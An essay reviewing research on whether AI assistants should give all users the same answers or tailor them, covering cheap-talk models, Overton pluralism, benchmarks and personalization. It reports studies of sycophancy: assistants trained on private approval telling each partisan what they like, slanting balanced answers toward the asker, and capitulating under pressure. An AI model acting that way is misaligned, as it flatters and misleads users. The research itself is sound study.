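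Battaglini and Makarov (2010), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, tested the two-state model on 48 Princeton students, who played for money. In the games designed for mutual discipline, senders told the truth 43% of the time to one receiver alone and 62.5% of the time to the other, but 94% of the time when both got the same message. In the games designed for subversion, adding a receiver with opposed interests reduced truth-telling from 97% to 80%, where the theory predicted a fall to 50%. But the original receiver, who had acted on 97% of private messages, acted on only 22% of public ones.

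The students were poor judges of when to trust a message. In the private games where senders' messages were little more reliable than a coin toss, receivers still acted on more than 80% of them. In another game, senders were honest 92% of the time because a friendly receiver was also listening, but the receiver whose interests conflicted with the sender's acted on just 17% of the messages. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that these receivers considered only their own conflict with the sender and overlooked the friendly receiver. Such mistakes became rarer with practice. So a public source may be honest and still have trouble persuading people who expect it to be against them.

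### An assistant trained on private approval

Training can give an assistant incentives similar to those of a senator seeking votes. Suppose developers score each private chat mainly by the user's approval, with a smaller bonus for accuracy. The scores then match the senator's first table. If prices did not rise, the assistant scores one point less for telling a Democrat so than for saying they rose. Each chat is scored separately, like a private meeting, so training favors telling members of each party what they like. If developers instead had a Democrat and a Republican rate the same answer and added their scores, the true answer would score 2 points higher than the false one, whether or not prices rose. Some deliberation platforms already rank contributions by how much agreement they attract across political divides, according to Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*.

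Farrell and Gibbons assume that listeners understand the speaker's motives. Such listeners ignore worthless private claims and lose only the information they might have had. The Princeton students suggest that real users would believe many of those claims, which is worse. But the model leaves out reputation, which gives a company a reason to be honest if it fears its users will compare answers.

Joint scoring can also reward a speaker for saying nothing. Suppose that, without news, Democrats keep acting as if prices rose and Republicans as if they did not. If the senator stays silent, one party is right and pleased, which is worth 3 points, and the other is wrong but content. Silence therefore scores higher than telling everyone the truth, which is worth 2 points. Farrell and Gibbons show that a speaker in this position may prefer to "remain inscrutable", even though an honest public statement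 would be credible. Developers who reward only answers that both parties like could end up with an assistant that calls every contested question complicated and says nothing more.

The cheap-talk model does not always fit, because users can check some of what an assistant tells them, for instance by following a link to a study. Koessler (2008), in *Lobbying with two audiences*, analyzed speakers who can prove their claims. With such speakers, mutual discipline can no longer occur, but mutual subversion becomes possible.

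Proof makes private honesty easier because listeners can draw conclusions when it is missing. If the senator in the first table can produce the study, Democrats who aren't shown it will infer that it found no price rise, since the senator would have shown them one that did. The senator therefore gains nothing by hiding the study, and Democrats learn the truth without a public meeting.

Mutual subversion requires different motives. Suppose the senator gains 1 point from a welcome truth and loses 3 from an unwelcome one, and each party is quicker than the other to accept the answer it likes. In private, both parties can still treat silence as bad news and so learn the truth. They can't both do this in public, because either finding would be good news for one party and bad news for the other. Publishing the study would therefore lose the senator 2 points overall whatever it found. Whatever people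 conclude from silence, that conclusion will mislead at least one party in one of the two cases, and in that case the senator would rather stay silent than take the loss, so the audience can no longer count on learning the truth. Koessler found that the speaker is always better off speaking publicly in situations like this, so a preference for public statements is not always a sign of candor.

The result suggests that an assistant's links and documents could partly substitute for a mixed audience. But the senator's study proves the whole answer, whereas a link usually supports only part of it, and listeners have to notice what is missing. The users in Chandra and colleagues' simulations reached wrong conclusions because they mistook selected true reports for a random sample.

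### Do language models pull people together?

The scoring example suggests that assistants will give different users increasingly different answers. In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Dylan Matthews expects the opposite. He divides communication technologies into diverging ones, which split people's sense of reality, and converging ones, which bring it closer together. Social media is diverging because its algorithms select different material for each person. Matthews classes language models as converging.

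In January 2026, an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good, who was driving a car in Minneapolis. People on X argued about whether a video showed Good trying to run the agent over, and some asked Grok. Grok answered that she was not trying to, which displeased many of the conservatives in the discussion, even though Grok's owner, Elon Musk, is popular with them. Matthews says that Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers because they learned from much the same text.

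The philosopher Dan Williams developed the idea in a March 2026 essay, *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, which introduced the word "technocratising", according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026). Williams argues that social media moved influence from experts to the public, and that language models are moving some of it back. In a passage quoted in Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (2026), he argues that companies hoping to sell expert-level intelligence lose money and reputation if their products spread partisan nonsense. In another passage, which a user reposted on the forum pixls.us, he adds that chatbots may persuade people better than human experts do because they can keep answering questions indefinitely and don't talk down to anyone.

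Matthews compares language models to American network television. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions in use at dinnertime were tuned to one of three evening newscasts, and ten years later the figure was still 75%. The networks competed for the same broad audience and relied on the same official sources, so their reports were much alike. But a shared reference point can be wrong, and Matthews does not regard this as a golden age. In 1961, CBS fired the correspondent Howard K. Smith for speaking up for the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation in the South. Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) observes that the same broad agreement "helped the government wage a barbaric war in the name of lies".

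The comparison is weaker on whether people share a common source, which matters most here. Everyone watching CBS saw the same broadcast, and two viewers could argue about it the next day knowing they had seen the same thing. Matthews's case depends on the premise that language models "behave basically the same way for everyone" until users give them context. Matthews thinks few people, such as programmers with elaborate custom instructions, supply enough context to make much difference. But a memory feature supplies context without any effort from the user. Matthews's greatest doubt about the theory is sycophancy. Matthews guesses that it becomes severe only for a minority after long conversations and that the threat of lawsuits is pushing companies to reduce it, but admits to not knowing.

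The Argument defends a similar thesis on different grounds. A handful of companies, whose researchers trained at the same institutions and use overlapping data, now produce answers for hundreds of millions of people. It concedes that users can get a model to argue for almost any position, but replies that centralized production can still yield divergent output, as it did with the printing press. That may be a good reply to someone worried about who controls information, but it does not help the two neighbors, who consult the output and may lack the shared text that two readers of the same printed book could compare.

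Other forecasts range from isolation to very little change. Scientific American's *AI Will Turn Our Lives into The Truman Show* predicts that each person will end up in their own digital world, leaving societies without the shared understanding they need to make collective decisions. According to *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), AI is more likely to reinforce people's existing habits, and most people will continue to consume little political news. The converging thesis describes what assistants do when they know nothing about the user, while the private-approval model describes what training encourages once they do. If both are right, the answers people get will diverge as assistants learn more about them.

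### A vetted source for deliberation

Organizers of public deliberation tried to give participants common facts long before chatbots existed. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly heard testimony from a range of experts, and deliberative polls, which survey people before and after organized discussion, give everyone the same balanced briefing. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind discuss an AI "expert on tap" that could serve the same purpose by answering participants' questions, using either web searches or a balanced set of documents that people had vetted beforehand.

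How far answers can diverge depends partly on whether the assistant searches the web or uses a fixed set of documents. An assistant that searches the web may find different pages for a question about "job protection" and one about "import taxes". With a fixed set, organizers can let both sides inspect the documents before the discussion starts, and participants can trace an answer back to a text that everyone has. The assistant could still select from the documents to suit the person asking, so vetting them does not guarantee consistent answers, but anyone who suspects an omission can check the documents.

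Tessler and colleagues also suggest that AI could help people privately, one at a time, before the group meets, by explaining the proposals, testing their assumptions and helping them put their views into words. This could greatly help people who find it hard to speak up, but Tessler and colleagues warn that coaching which builds rapport also creates opportunities for manipulation. They also warn against "cooking the books", by which they mean improving the information in ways that silence minority views or take decisions away from participants.

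Enríquez and colleagues treat sycophancy as a threat to the whole project, because a facilitator sometimes has to challenge people, and an assistant built to satisfy them will avoid doing so. They still allow some personalization, provided the platform holds everyone to the same standards. In one study they describe, participants felt better represented when they read comments similar to their own views before opposing ones. A platform could order the comments differently for each person while showing everyone the same ones.

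There is little evidence on AI as an information source inside real deliberations. In *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*, Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in simulated social media discussions and found that AI-written summaries raised the quality of people's comments, but they did not test an AI expert that answers questions. DeepMind's mediation system, the Habermas Machine, drafts a single statement for a group to criticize and revise, but its designers did not address whether the opinions that went into it were well informed.

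### Identical answers or compatible ones

The second premise of the argument for consistency is that a source can be a shared reference point only if people who disagree get the same substance from it. Some uses require less. Two answers are logically compatible if both could be true, but this is a weak test, since two one-sided selections of true facts would pass it. A more useful test is whether someone who has read one answer could read the other without feeling misled.

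Fact-checking needs an AI assistant to give everyone the same verdict with the same confidence. If it tells one neighbor that a claim is "almost certainly true" and another that it is "probably true", the answers are compatible, but the second neighbor has a reason to keep arguing. The supporting explanation can vary more. The assistant could show one neighbor a government price index and the other a study of store receipts, as long as it would show both sources to either neighbor on request.

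Pupils need AI answers with the same substance on whatever the examination covers. On other topics, the answers only need to be compatible. A twelve-year-old may learn only that the tariffs raised the price of washing machines, while an older pupil learns by how much and who paid. The simple answer has to be a less detailed version of the full one, so that the younger pupil can add to it later without unlearning anything.

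Goltsman and Pavlov show that combining public and private messages can work better than complete uniformity. In one of their examples, the speaker knows a number between 0 and 1. One listener shares the speaker's aims, and the other would like to act as if the number were 0.25 higher. The speaker first announces to both whether the number is above or below about 0.73. If it is above, the speaker then privately tells the first listener the exact value. On a scale where 0 is a perfect result for the speaker, this scores −0.129 on average, compared with −0.135 for the best purely public arrangement and −0.146 for the best purely private one. The gain is small, but it comes from a private message that adds detail to the public one without contradicting it.

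Public debate needs identical answers on the facts that decide the issue, such as whether the tariffs cost a household $50 or $500. On other points, some variety may help. If one citizen has read mainly about prices and another mainly about jobs, they can meet and pool what they know, and together they will be better informed than either was alone. That works only if they know their answers were partial, because people who believe their answers were complete will be more inclined to doubt each other than to combine their information. People who vote without ever meeting cannot combine it at all.

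## Giving everyone the full range of reasonable views

An assistant could keep people from mistaking a partial answer for a complete one by giving everyone all the serious views at once. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) named this approach Overton pluralism and listed it alongside steerable and distributional pluralism. They objected that the usual training methods fit a model to the average person's preferences and treat disagreement as noise.

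They begin by sorting the possible answers to a question. An answer is *correct* if someone can verify it conclusively, or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. It is *reasonable* if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. The set of all reasonable answers to a question *x* is its Overton window, W(*x*), after the political scientists' term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. A model M is Overton-pluralistic if

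M(*x*) = W(*x*)

so that it gives all the reasonable answers and no others, either as a list or combined in one text.

Overton pluralism is fully compatible with consistency because its definition does not depend on who is asking. The model only has to stop giving a single verdict, and there is a good case for that on questions of value, because a model that picks one answer passes on whatever its training happened to favor. Sorensen and colleagues add that models tend to give advice confidently but inconsistently, and that this advice sways people's judgment.

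On questions of fact, giving everyone the same range of views can fail to help anyone find the answer. If an assistant would list the same views about washing machine prices whether or not the tariffs had raised them, the list is no evidence of whether they did. Users could still learn something from the studies cited for each view, or from a statement of how strong the evidence for each one is.

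### Who decides what is reasonable

Sorensen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide which answers count as reasonable. Researchers could survey a population, group similar answers, and drop the groups with too little support. Or they could list unreasonable answers and check whether a model gives any of them.

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, took the survey route with 1,208 Americans and 60 questions. Each participant answered three questions in their own words and voted on other participants' statements. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how well the answers of eight AI models represented their view. An algorithm then grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. An answer covered a viewpoint if that group's average rating was at least 4, which gives the score

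coverage = viewpoints covered / viewpoints in the window

On gun control, the participants fell into six groups. An answer that represented only the demand for stricter laws (61% of participants) and a mixed position (5%) would score 2/6, or 0.33. It would score 0.66 if the groups were weighted by size. Across all the questions, the eight models had an average unweighted score of 0.39. Even someone who read all eight answers would have found only 69% of the viewpoints well represented.

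These scores depend heavily on where the researchers draw the line. A 10% support threshold would remove the mixed position on gun control and at least one of the four remaining views, which together have 34% support. The window also depends on whom the researchers ask. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, found only four works on Overton pluralism that met their criteria, and all four measured a population as a whole rather than working out separate windows for different countries or social groups. If a company used separate windows, users in Poland and India could get different ranges of views on the same question, and the assistant would be audience-dependent again. A single worldwide window would avoid that, but it might leave out opinions that are common in a small country.

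Companies already limit the positions their models will argue for. *POW* (2025) mapped these positions and found that most models would not or could not argue for authoritarian views of the left or the right, or for views that were socially liberal and economically right-wing. The limits also change over time. The range covered by Meta's Llama models grew from version 2 to version 4, to about half of the map. Two people who use different assistants, or the same one a year apart, may therefore see different ranges of views even if neither range was adapted to them.

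### The same views, told differently

An assistant can mention every view to everyone and still take the asker's side. Imagine that it recognizes three views on whether the tariffs have been good for the country. It gives the Democrat in Ohio this answer:

> The tariffs have raised the price of washing machines and many other goods, and poorer families feel it most because they spend a larger share of their income on such things. Some people would keep tariffs only for industries the military depends on, such as steel. Supporters claim that the tariffs protect jobs.

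The Republican in Texas gets this one:

> The tariffs have let American factories hire again in towns that had been losing work for decades, and those jobs also support local shops and schools. Some people would keep tariffs only for industries the military depends on, such as steel. Critics claim that the tariffs raise prices.

The two answers include the same views but differ in substance, because they give those views different weight and confidence. Each answer opens with the view its user probably holds and gives it 29 words, compared with six for the opposing view. Each also states the first view as fact and the last as something people "claim". A program that checks only whether each view appears would still give both answers full marks.

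Human ratings can catch this, but only if everyone rates the same text. Many tariff supporters would give the first answer a low mark for how well it represents their views. If only Democrats rated the first answer and only Republicans rated the second, both groups might feel well represented, and the assistant would score highly by flattering each group. Poole-Dayan and colleagues avoided this problem by showing the same answers to people of all opinions. A developer could also set the format in advance, giving each view equal space and using an order that does not depend on the user.

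Real models go further and leave out some views altogether. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, collected about 1,200 Reddit threads, split the comments into single claims, and checked how many appeared in models' answers. Models covered fewer claims when the prompt revealed what the user believed. Reddit's users are not typical of the public, and one reviewer objected that the method mostly ignores how common each opinion is. Neither limitation explains the drop in coverage, since the only change was that the model learned the user's opinion.

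### Building a model that gives the range

When Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) simply asked a model for several perspectives in *Modular Pluralism*, the answers often followed a rigid template of "on one hand", "on the other", "therefore". They instead trained six small models on news and social media from the American left, center and right. Each small model comments on the user's question, and a larger model combines the comments into one answer. When the larger model was the one behind ChatGPT at the time, the answers covered 50% more of the relevant values than the best alternative they tested. With Meta's Llama 2, they covered 28% more.

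This design makes omissions easy to repair. If the answers leave out a community's views, developers can train another small model on that community's writing without changing the large one. But somebody still has to choose the communities, and six models trained on American political media are unlikely to provide much information about how farmers in Punjab see trade.

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained a single model to give several views without being asked to. They used a collection of social situations, each paired with at least five distinct perspectives. During training, the model wrote several answers to each prompt, and a scoring program compared the perspectives in each answer with those in the collection. Training then made the answers that scored above the average for their prompt more likely.

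Most of the score comes from coverage, the share of the collection's perspectives that the answer matches. Each perspective in the answer can match only one in the collection, so a vague sentence cannot earn credit for several. Uniqueness has a fifth of the weight. If an answer offers four perspectives, two of them nearly identical, and matches three of the five in the collection, its coverage is 3/5 and its uniqueness is 3/4. Keeping to the required format earns a small bonus. When Fu and colleagues removed the uniqueness reward, the answers kept getting longer, because padding was an easy way to get more matches.

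The training raised a small model's average score from 21 to 47 on test questions from the same collection. The model has 8 billion parameters. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 scored 39 when told to give several perspectives, and so did a version of the six-model system. But on an automated version of Poole-Dayan and colleagues' test, the trained model scored 0.43 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.44. The collection's perspectives may explain part of the difference between the two tests. ChatGPT wrote them and people only checked them afterward, so the small model learned to reproduce ChatGPT's descriptions of people's views. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that these descriptions may favor the values of majority groups.

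### When the user pushes back

An assistant may give a good first answer and then abandon it later in the conversation. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue that pluralism depends on whether disagreement stays visible inside a single conversation, and whether the assistant changes its position because of reasons or because of pressure. They criticize researchers for looking at the variety of views across all users instead, because an assistant that agrees with everyone will express a wide variety overall while each user hears only their own view.

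They wrote 198 short conversations about matters such as health, money and civic life. In each one, the user asks for guidance while expressing a contested opinion, then insists on a stronger version of it without new evidence or argument. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved toward the user in 73% of cases. Independent coders judged that 18% of its revisions rested on a new reason, 49% were simply capitulation, and the rest were mixed. The model acknowledged that a view was only one among several in 25% of its first replies and 12% of its second. On a subset of 100 conversations, OpenAI's GPT-4o moved toward the user 81% of the time.

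Vishwarupe and colleagues also scored each reply to pressure as *S* × *G* × *R*, so a 0 on any term makes the whole score 0. *S* is 1 if the reply marks the limits of the view it expresses, and *G* is 1 if it names the conflict with other views or with the evidence. *R* ranges from 0, if the model gives in, to 1, if it revises its view based on reasons or holds firm with a proper explanation. Claude averaged 0.21 and GPT-4o averaged 0.14.

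This was a small stress test of two models that are no longer the newest, and most users do not push so hard. The coders also had to count doubtful revisions as giving in, which would tend to make the figure for capitulation too high, although Vishwarupe and colleagues call it a lower bound. They are more careful about the word "principled", and point out that one coder might accept personal experience as a reason for changing position where another would demand published research. Someone therefore has to decide which reasons count, which raises the same dispute as deciding which views are reasonable.

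Even if the true rates are somewhat lower, they matter for the two neighbors who disagree about tariffs. Both could start with the same balanced answer and then push the assistant in opposite directions. At Claude's rate, the assistant would move toward both of them 54% of the time if the two conversations were independent. The models did best when the user's claim could be checked against facts and worst on interpersonal and professional questions. That is unfortunate for Overton pluralism, which is most useful where facts alone cannot settle the question.

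### One-sided answers and false balance

In June 2026, the Washington Post tested whether chatbots present both sides of political questions in the first place. According to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, a short summary of the test, the newspaper queried six models directly, without any personalization, and limited each answer to 30 words. It then sorted the answers by whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) gives the full results for four of the models:

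| Company | Only left-leaning | Both | Only right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| Anthropic | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| xAI | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Google | 7% | 93% | 0% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave an exclusively right-leaning answer just once. That answer made up about 3% of the total, so each model must have answered only about 30 questions. Answers were also limited to 30 words, and a model that would present both sides in a full page may present only one in that space. But Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same limit and nearly always presented both.

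The test measured one-sidedness, which is a different fault from giving different audiences different answers. GPT-5.5 could give every user the same left-leaning answer and still be consistent. A two-sided answer also isn't necessarily Overton-pluralistic, since an answer with one argument for gun control and one against might represent only two of the six groups that Poole-Dayan and colleagues found.

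The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes two answers that show how hard it is to decide which views are reasonable. GPT-5.5 argued only against the death penalty, although most Americans have supported it for decades. By Sorensen and colleagues' definition, it left out a reasonable view. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for using the US military to conquer new territory, which was that expansion could strengthen the economy. The Decoder objects that some positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights, and that a chatbot that defends them for the sake of balance would be treating facts and basic rights as matters of opinion.

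Giving two sides equal space suggests that they are equally well supported, a problem known as false balance. Overton pluralism should not require equal space on settled facts, because a question with a correct answer does not need a range of answers. But its definition of a reasonable answer includes anything that enough people believe. If a third of the public rejects a claim that researchers have conclusively verified, the denial still counts as reasonable even though the claim counts as correct. Sorensen and colleagues allow developers to impose further restrictions. They also suggest that model outputs include how much support or certainty each answer has, though they note that models are not good at this.

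An assistant should label public support for a claim separately from the claim's certainty. If 40% of adults believed that foreign exporters had paid the whole cost of a tariff, and customs records showed that American importers had paid nearly all of it, the label "40% support" would be accurate about public opinion but badly misleading about the tariff. A better rule would include factual claims in the range of reasonable views based only on the evidence, and use popularity to choose which values to include. The assistant could still mention that many people believe the exporters paid.

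### The user who needs a verdict

Adam Johnson, the West Virginia voter who worked through a ballot with ChatGPT, had to decide how to vote. People who face a decision like this may find a survey of opinions evasive and might switch to an assistant that tells them what they want to hear.

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how strong that temptation is. They had 7,434 Americans rate answers to 20 divisive policy questions, on topics such as abortion and gun control. Some answers argued for one side, while others gave each side a short paragraph and closed by acknowledging the tradeoffs. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants' average approval was about 0.75 for an answer that took their own side and below 0.5 for one that took the other. The balanced answers scored 0.68 among people on the more conservative side of an issue and 0.69 among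 those on the more liberal side, less than 10% below the score for answers that took their side.

Approval fell much more on some issues. Among opponents of legal abortion, it fell by 26% when the answer also gave the other side. One participant rejected a balanced answer about school vouchers because "there are not two sides of this coin". Another, rating a default answer from xAI's Grok on gun control, liked that it gave its position immediately. The study also asked people to judge single answers to questions they had not chosen, and it is easier to be generous then than when deciding how to vote.

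Adding more views will not necessarily please users. Stray and colleagues point out that adding perspectives to an answer can only raise its coverage score, but may lower approval by making the answer longer or including something readers dislike. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models with higher coverage tended to seem more politically slanted to people, but they compared only seven models, so the pattern may be due to chance.

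An assistant can help people decide without choosing for them by explaining which priorities would justify each view. It could tell everyone how much the tariffs cost a typical household, and that someone who would pay that much to protect factory jobs and cares little about the tariffs' other effects has good reason to support them. Both neighbors would read the same sentence and could reach opposite conclusions without disagreeing about the facts. Users who want the assistant to apply their priorities and tell them how to vote are asking for steerable pluralism.

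## The case for assistants that adapt to each user's values

If voters ask an assistant to apply their own priorities to a ballot, the right recommendation will differ between them. Sorensen and colleagues call a model *steerably pluralistic* if it can meet such requests. Given a question and an attribute, such as a value, a political philosophy or a culture, the model has to give an answer that is consistent with the attribute or follows from it. The definition leaves open who chooses the attribute. The user might state it, or the assistant might guess it from old conversations.

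*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies personalization as a form of steerable pluralism in which the model is steered toward one user's values. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish the two, because a system can predict one person's preferences without representing anyone else's.

### Why a single recommendation favors some people's values

People who agree on the facts may still rank liberty and security differently, so an assistant that recommends the same policy to all of them has to use somebody's ranking. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, point out that the ranking usually comes from a few developers and the people who rate answers for them, typically fewer than 100. They compare a personalized model to a tailored suit. By that comparison, personalization matters most to people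 whose values are far from the average.

Defenders of personalization also argue that users are entitled to advice based on their own values. A client expects a financial adviser to work from the client's own aims, and would object if the adviser used the average aims of all clients. Defenders see no reason why an assistant should have more authority over its users' values than an adviser has. Requests that call for such advice are also common. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) sampled 10,000 opening requests to chatbots and found that a quarter of those asking for personal advice involved a conflict between values.

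Kirk and colleagues take the risks as seriously as the benefits, and regard many of them as closely connected. An assistant that knows its user well is more useful, which may also make it harder to do without. It may also confirm the user's biases, and society may become more polarized if enough people use such assistants. Kirk and colleagues do not claim that personalization gives people what they would endorse on reflection. They propose limits at three levels. The law would forbid personalizing a model to produce incitement to genocide, for example. Within the law, each company would set its own limits, so one might allow a far-left or far-right assistant and another only centrist ones. Users would control the rest, such as reading level and style.

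### How steering works

Personalization makes a model's choice of the next word depend on the user as well as the text so far, so P(next word | text so far) becomes P(next word | text so far, user). The simplest way to do this is to put an instruction or a profile before the question. More elaborate methods are not always better. Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025) collected health questions in *VITAL* and found that prompting each of eight older models to take a given perspective worked better than the multi-model method from *Modular Pluralism*.

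Developers can also fit the reward model, which predicts raters' preferences during training, to one person's or group's ratings instead of everyone's. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people preferred models trained on their own ratings over ordinary models and over models with a profile in the prompt. People also like flattery, so this preference does not show that the answers reflected their values.

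Reward models that reflect an individual's preferences are still hard to build. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on pairs of good answers, only one of which met the particular user's needs. The best model, a general-purpose one, picked the right answer 76% of the time in its best subject area, where chance is 50%. Even this overstates how well it adapted to individual users, because the general-purpose models did not see user profiles in the main test. They beat chance because individual needs partly overlap with what most people like. Reward models designed for personalization scored only 49% to 68%, although they had only one question per user to learn from.

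### Testing whether an answer reflects the user's values

A model that changes its answer after learning something about the user may be relying on a stereotype rather than giving an answer that suits them. Poole and Jahanbakhsh designed a benchmark that compares answers with people's self-reported values. They selected 152 people with widely differing profiles from 959 Americans who had completed a 57-item questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of 19 basic values. An AI model wrote 1,501 situations in which two values conflict, each ending in an open request for advice.

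For each situation, the system first rates every value's relevance, *r*, as 0, 0.5 or 1. It multiplies this by *u*, which measures how much the user cares about the value compared with their own average:

*s* = *u* × *r*

Suppose someone who is thinking of leaving the family business scores 1.2 for independence and 0.8 for tradition. If tradition is fully relevant to the decision (a weight of 1) and independence only partly (0.5), multiplying each score by its weight gives 0.8 for tradition and 0.6 for independence. Tradition therefore ranks first in this case, even though the person generally cares more about independence. The assistant receives the two values with the highest products, along with any relevant values that matter little to the user. A second model then rates how strongly the answer expresses each relevant value, and the benchmark compares the resulting ranking with the user's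 own, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Information or training given to the model | Average match with the user's ranking |
|---|---|
| None | 0.13 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.13 |
| Full value profile | 0.29 |
| Most relevant values only | 0.37 |
| Most relevant values, plus extra training for each value | 0.52 |

Knowing a user's politics and other demographic details barely helped, which undermines the common argument that a company can serve people's values by guessing which party they support. The main tests used a small model, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed the same pattern. Users who cared most about status, achievement or wealth tended to get poorer matches, probably because developers train models to be cautious and considerate. Human readers also noticed less difference than the table shows. When the model received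 only the most relevant values, readers' ratings of how strongly its answers expressed those values rose from 4.44 to 4.62 on a six-point scale. The benchmark measures reasoning quality but not factual accuracy, so an answer that distorted the facts to suit the user could still get full marks.

An assistant steered toward a user's values may also drift back to its original leanings during a conversation. Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026), in *Model vs. User*, staged ten-turn conversations between an assistant steered toward one value and a simulated user who pushed for the same value or its opposite. Without steering, the three assistants they tested favored independence over security and concern for others over power. When the user and the steering pulled in opposite directions, whichever matched the assistant's original leaning usually prevailed, and steering effects that looked successful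 early often faded or reversed.

An assistant can also reach the user's preferred conclusion for the wrong reasons. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) compared how heavily models and institutions weighed each piece of information. Given the same applicants from old German credit records, one model approved 5.5% and another 68%, yet their accuracy differed by only about four percentage points. Neither model weighed the information in much the same way as the lender. Imitating the lender more closely would not necessarily have been better, because its decisions gave weight to applicants' sex and whether they were foreign workers.

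### Can competition protect users?

A company that knows someone's values could use them to manipulate that person. Poole and Jahanbakhsh concede that no change to their method could remove this risk, because advice that fits a person's values is also likely to be more persuasive. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, competition between companies protects users even if no company shares their interests.

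In their model, each user has to make a decision, such as which medicine to take, and the best choice depends on something the user does not know. Several companies know more, but each has its own preferences about what users do. The companies first commit to how their assistants will behave. Each user then picks an assistant, talks to it and decides. With personalization, a company can set a separate policy for every user.

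The main assumption, Weak Market Alignment, requires that each company's interests divide into separate pieces, one for each user's decision. It also requires that each user's interests be a mixture of the companies' pieces for that user, with no negative weights. For example, one company might gain when a patient chooses an effective drug and another when the patient chooses a cheap one, while the patient cares about both, so neither company's interests exactly match the patient's.

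The theorem applies to Nash equilibria, in which no company can gain by changing its own policy alone. In every such equilibrium, each user does at least as well as they would with a perfectly loyal assistant that had only the information the companies have in common. If the assumption holds only approximately, the guarantee weakens accordingly.

The proof starts by assuming that some user does worse than this. Any company could offer that user the loyal assistant's policy, and the user would switch to it without affecting anyone else. Since the market is in equilibrium, no company would gain from making the offer, so none of the companies' pieces would increase. The user's interests are a mixture of those pieces, so the user would not gain either, which contradicts the assumption that the user was doing worse.

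If every company has to use one policy for everyone, the guarantee can fail. Suppose two companies know which of 20 candidates would be best for two voters with the same interests. A voter gets 1 point for picking the right candidate, 0.1 for staying home, and 0.05 on average for guessing, so an uninformed voter stays home. The first company gains 1 point if the first voter chooses well and 3 points if the second stays home. The second company gains the same amounts with the voters swapped. With a single public policy, a company that informs one voter also informs the other, so it gains 1 point and loses 3. Both companies can therefore end up saying nothing useful, and both voters stay home. With separate policies, each company informs the voter it wants to inform, and both voters choose well.

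Both voters in this example learn the same truth from different companies, so it does not support giving people different facts. Collina and colleagues also show that a single policy can work just as well under stronger conditions, namely that each company's interests are a mixture of its users' interests and that the company can disclose everything it knows.

Real markets may break several of the model's assumptions. In the model, users try the assistants and choose the one that leads to the best decisions. Patients may eventually discover that a drug did not work, but voters seldom learn whether an assistant informed them well, and may judge it by whether it agrees with them. Real companies can also change an assistant after people have come to rely on it. A rival that lacks a user's history may not know what a loyal assistant would say to that user. And if all the companies mainly want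 people to keep chatting, their combined interests may not match any user's interest in the truth.

For public debate, the most serious gap in the model is its assumption that each user's payoff depends only on that user's own decision. An election result depends on everyone's votes, and the model places no value on neighbors having the same facts. Collina and colleagues tested their alignment conditions on survey data and found that mixtures of several AI models' answers matched the opinions of demographic groups better than any single model did. But this test measured the AI models' answers, and the theorem depends on what companies want.

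### Requested and inferred adaptation

Defenders can most easily justify adaptation that the user has asked for. According to Kirk and colleagues, asking people for their preferences involves them in a conscious choice, while inferring preferences from behavior treats them as passive. Inference is also unreliable. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on simulated users who revealed preferences only in passing, for instance in an email they wanted to polish. OpenAI's models of the time identified or followed those preferences in 37% to 48% of cases, while random guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice version. The models did worse when a preference ran against the stereotype of the user's group. A small model that Jiang and colleagues trained for the task reached 55%, so accuracy is likely to improve.

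A company needs permission to use its guesses about a user's values, however accurate they are. Poole and Jahanbakhsh argue that even an inferred profile requires informed consent that the user can withdraw. But consent can be too broad to mean much. Someone who turned on memory to get vegetarian recipes has not asked for answers about farm subsidies tailored to a vegetarian. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) links stored profiles to more agreement with the user, which this person is even less likely to have requested.

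There is little direct evidence on whether personalization affects people differently when they have asked for it. Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for five days. Some chatbots used summaries of earlier conversations, some used answers to a survey, and some had no personal information. People's sense of closeness to the chatbot depended more on repeated use than on personalization, although the two kinds had different effects on how people took advice and shared information. However, participants had not asked for either kind, since the survey was presented as an eligibility check.

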